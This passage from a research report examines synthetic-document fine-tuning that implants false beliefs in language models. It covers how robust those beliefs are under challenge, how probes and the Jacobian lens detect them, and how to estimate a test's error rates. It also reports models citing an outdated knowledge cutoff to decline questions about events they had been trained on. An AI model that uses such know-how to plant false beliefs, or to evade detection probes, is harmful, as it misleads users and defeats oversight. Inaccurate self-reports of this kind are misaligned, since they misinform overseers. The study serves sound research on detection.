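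In the Kansas example, 59% of voters actually rejected the amendment. After the warning, the prompted model correctly answered that the amendment had failed, but the document-trained model still claimed that it had passed by 52% to 48%. When the researchers asked the document-trained model to find the errors in a text containing the same false result, it questioned a detail about when an abortion ban took effect and repeated that the amendment had passed.

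Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3 32B and tested whether longer reasoning would weaken its belief in them. They told the model to examine its beliefs critically, in up to 30 steps or as if it had a full working day. None of their methods for lengthening its reasoning consistently weakened the implanted beliefs. The model switched between the false and true versions of a fact during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, whichever version it had started with. It may therefore have kept the implanted beliefs because it rarely reconsiders anything, not because it held them firmly.

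The researchers also compared belief with pretence. A model told to pretend a fact was true did well on ordinary questions, but was much less likely to keep up the pretence when a false answer could cause real harm. In the same situations, document-trained models continued to state subtle facts and false accounts of events before the cutoff.

The way the training text presents a claim also affects whether a model believes it. Labelling every document as false weakened only the egregious beliefs. But when the researchers trained models on conversations that included an instruction to pretend, and then removed the instruction, the models no longer accepted the false claims. So a record that a developer trained a model on a false claim does not establish that the model believes it.

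In a further test, document-trained models often abandoned the implanted fact when a simulated web search returned the true account. But a search that returned the false account had a similar effect on unaltered models, so the experiment mainly shows that models' answers tend to follow search results.

Sutradhar and Roger repeated several of these tests with 25 smaller models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact. They compared these models with one they had trained to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. On simple questions about new facts, this model acted on the fact without citing the prompt 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 other facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. However, it gave up the facts more readily than the document-trained models when users disagreed. This supports the earlier finding that document training produces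 more robust beliefs than prompting. Anthropic researchers took part in both studies, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

### What the activations show

Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 statements about unrelated subjects and applied it to the implanted facts. For all but the most egregious facts, the probe mostly classified the false version as true and the real version as false. It did this for both prompted and document-trained models, although the prompted models often abandoned the facts when challenged. A positive result from this probe therefore doesn't show whether a model holds a lasting belief or has only accepted the claim temporarily.

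The researchers then looked for any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. These *adversarial probes* detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

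The true implanted facts were a control, because without them a probe could succeed by detecting that a fact came from invented documents. When the researchers left them out, the probes detected more of the false facts about events before the cutoff, so the training had left traces unrelated to truth.

Even with this control, detecting an implanted fact with a probe doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. One adversarial probe relied partly on features associated with hypothetical situations and normality. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have responded to their tone.

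Sutradhar and Roger used a different method, the *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations from the middle of a model into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared while a model was producing an answer. These words appeared when document-trained models handled false facts they had not been trained on, but hardly at all for the false facts they had been trained on. This is some evidence that the models weren't internally treating the implanted facts as false, though a model might represent disbelief in a way that the lens doesn't translate into those words.

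### The model that uses inverse-cube gravity and calls it false

The tests can also give opposite results for the same model. Slocum and colleagues report that the model trained on inverse-cube gravity uses that law to solve physics problems, but can identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that states it. The transcripts in their appendix are about the Kansas vote, so they don't show how the gravity model worded its criticism.

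The instruction may explain part of the difference, because it described the text as the work of another model with false beliefs and asked what was wrong with it. Suppose the text makes three independent claims, and the model has a credence of 0.7 in the inverse cube law and 0.98 in each of the other two. The chance that the text contains an error is 1 − 0.7 × 0.98², or about 0.33. Given that there is an error, the chance that the law is false rises from 0.3 to 0.3 ÷ 0.33, or about 0.9. A model with a single, coherent credence could therefore use the law in a calculation and reject it in the text.

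The same reasoning applies to the Kansas model. If its credence in the false result was also 0.98, learning that one of the three claims was wrong would lower that credence only to about 0.66. The model would still rate the amendment as more likely than not to have passed.

Another test counts against this explanation. In the *context comparison*, the researchers show a model the true and false universe contexts and ask which is more likely to be true. The question favours neither, yet document-trained models did not reliably choose the false context for egregious facts. Reading the true context may have changed the models' beliefs, but a model that firmly believed the inverse cube law should have rejected that context.

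An interpretationist would look for the belief that best predicts all of the gravity model's behaviour. If a credence of about 0.7 predicted both the model's calculations and its criticism, they would conclude that the model weakly believes the inverse cube law. If no single credence predicted both, they might conclude that the model has no settled belief, or that it has different beliefs in different conversations.

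A representationalist would ask which internal states produce the two answers. The model believes the inverse square law if it represents that law as true and the inverse cube law only as the formula that physics exercises require. It might instead represent each law as true in some conversations. Neither would then be a full belief, because a full belief would guide the model's behaviour everywhere. An evaluator could test this by shifting the model's activations for the inverse cube law towards falsity while the model solves a problem. If it still used that law, its calculations probably wouldn't depend on taking the law to be true.

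In this report's working sense of belief, the model believes neither law, because neither consistently guides both its calculations and its judgements. It therefore doesn't share its developers' belief in the inverse square law, even though it can apply that law when criticising a text. It would also be useful to ask the model how long Mars's year is. If it calculates 2.3 Earth years in one conversation and recalls 1.88 in another, the inverse cube law has not affected what it knows about the planets.

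### What a model says about its own training

A developer can also compare company records with a model's statements about its version, what its training data covered and where customers use it. The records are more reliable than most answer keys, but a match is often weak evidence. Developers commonly put details such as a model's name in its training data or hidden instructions, so the model may only be repeating them. Questions about aspects of its training that nobody has described to the model are more informative.

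Slocum and colleagues told document-trained models that researchers had recently trained them on false information, and asked what it was. Models trained without the tag and the web text sometimes named the implanted fact. Models trained with both precautions almost never named it in a single reply, but a second model could often help them identify it over four turns.

The models that named the fact did not necessarily know how their developers had trained them. When the researchers asked about recently learned *true* information instead, the models mentioned the implanted fact about as often. They seem to have named it because it was easy to recall. The models also often named the fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, probably because so many training documents described it as surprising.

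In the same study, researchers asked models about events after the original knowledge cutoff. Unaltered models declined to answer 50% of the time because the event was too recent, which was consistent with their training records. Document-trained models gave the same reason 20% of the time, although the researchers had just trained them on tens of thousands of documents about the event. Their statements about the limits of their knowledge were therefore out of date, and they may have been repeating a cutoff learned from their original developer.

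The researchers left these refusals out of the belief rate. If they had counted them as failures to express the belief, the rate for document-trained models in this class could not have exceeded 80%.

### Measuring a test's errors

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* repeated some of Wang's experiments and argued that measurement is the main problem in this research, because models have collections of belief-like tendencies instead of clear, checkable beliefs. Implanted facts don't solve this problem, but they let a developer estimate how often a test is wrong. The *hit rate* is the share of models the test identifies as having a belief, out of those that do have it. The *false alarm rate* is the share it identifies as having the belief, out of those that don't.

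In the following invented example, a developer prepares three groups of 40 models and counts how many appear to believe that cakes bake at 450°F. One test asks a direct question, and the other asks again after challenging the model's answer:

| Invented example: group of 40 models | Accept 450°F when asked directly | Accept 450°F after a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on documents in which 450°F is correct | 38 | 32 |
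| Given hidden instructions to pretend 450°F is correct | 36 | 6 |
| Left unaltered | 2 | 1 |

The direct question has a hit rate of 38/40, or 95%. Its false alarm rate is 5% among the unaltered models but 90% among the pretending models. If the evaluator starts out thinking belief and pretence are equally likely, a positive result raises the chance of belief from 50% to only 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

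The challenge has a lower hit rate, 80%, but its false alarm rate among the pretending models is 15%. A positive result raises the chance of belief from 50% to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.15), or about 84%. A test's false alarm rate therefore depends on the alternative to belief, and a developer should measure it separately for each alternative that matters. These rates are also imprecise because each group has only 40 models. The 95% confidence interval for the 80% hit rate is about 68% to 92%.

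We can use the same figures to estimate how often the challenge would detect a known disagreement. Suppose the developer pairs a document-trained model that believes 450°F with an unaltered model that doesn't. If the errors are independent, the challenge classifies both models correctly in 78% of pairs (0.80 × 0.975). It misclassifies both as rejecting 450°F in 19.5% of pairs and both as accepting it in 2%. The developer would miss the disagreement in 21.5% of pairs, mostly because the challenge failed to detect the implanted belief.

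These calculations assume that the training worked. If the test identifies only 32 of the 40 document-trained models, it may have missed the other eight, or those eight may never have acquired the belief. A developer can use different tests to decide which models count as believers, but those tests also make errors. Starting with plausible facts reduces the problem because models accept them more readily. In the study by Slocum and colleagues, the probability a model assigned to a false answer before training accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures of success.

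As with the adversarial probes, the developer needs a control group trained on invented documents about true facts. Sutradhar and Roger wrote a matching true fact for every false one in their collection.

### Whether the results apply to ordinary beliefs

A test may work differently on implanted beliefs than on beliefs a model acquired in ordinary training. Developers implant a fact by training a finished model on thousands of documents about one subject, whereas most ordinary facts are scattered through a much larger and more varied collection of text. Slocum and colleagues found signs of this concentration in a small model trained without the tag. They compared the model's activations on unrelated web text before and after the training, and the differences still pointed to the implanted fact. A test based on activations could respond to this trace instead of the belief.

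The training can also affect how well a model distinguishes real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger measured the probability that models assigned to the existence of 24 real and 24 fictional things, the latter including both well-known inventions such as Hogwarts and new ones such as the "Ondari River". Document-trained models became much worse at telling the two groups apart, although their scores on three standard tests of ability hardly changed. A model like this might accept 450°F partly because it has become more likely to accept any claim. An evaluator can check for this by asking about other false claims that the documents never mentioned.

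Slocum and colleagues also implanted isolated facts, while many ordinary beliefs belong to larger systems. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* studied such beliefs by training models on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' views changed less on questions further from the training subject, but the change still affected a practical task used to measure gender bias.

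Some evidence suggests that the results apply to ordinary beliefs. Models trained only on English documents also gave the implanted answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Implanting facts worked at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones. The adversarial probes could not distinguish the most plausible implanted facts from ordinary knowledge. On Anthropic's research site, Slocum and colleagues call the method a partial success. The evidence is strongest for facts that contradict little of a model's existing knowledge, so an error rate measured on such facts is a better guide to ordinary beliefs than one measured on inverse-cube gravity.

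A developer that has two models with different knowledge cutoffs can check the test on ordinary beliefs without implanting any facts. Its records show which events happened between the two cutoffs. The newer model probably learned about them in ordinary training, and the older one can't have. By running the test on both models for a few hundred of these events, the developer can estimate the hit rate and the false alarm rate for ordinary beliefs. If these are close to the rates for implanted facts, the developer has reason to trust the implanted-fact rates more widely.

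The newer model may have missed some of the events, which would make the hit rate look too low. The check also covers only recent events. Developers rarely have a capable model whose training data never mentioned the temperature for baking a cake, so for long-established facts they still have to rely mainly on implanted beliefs.
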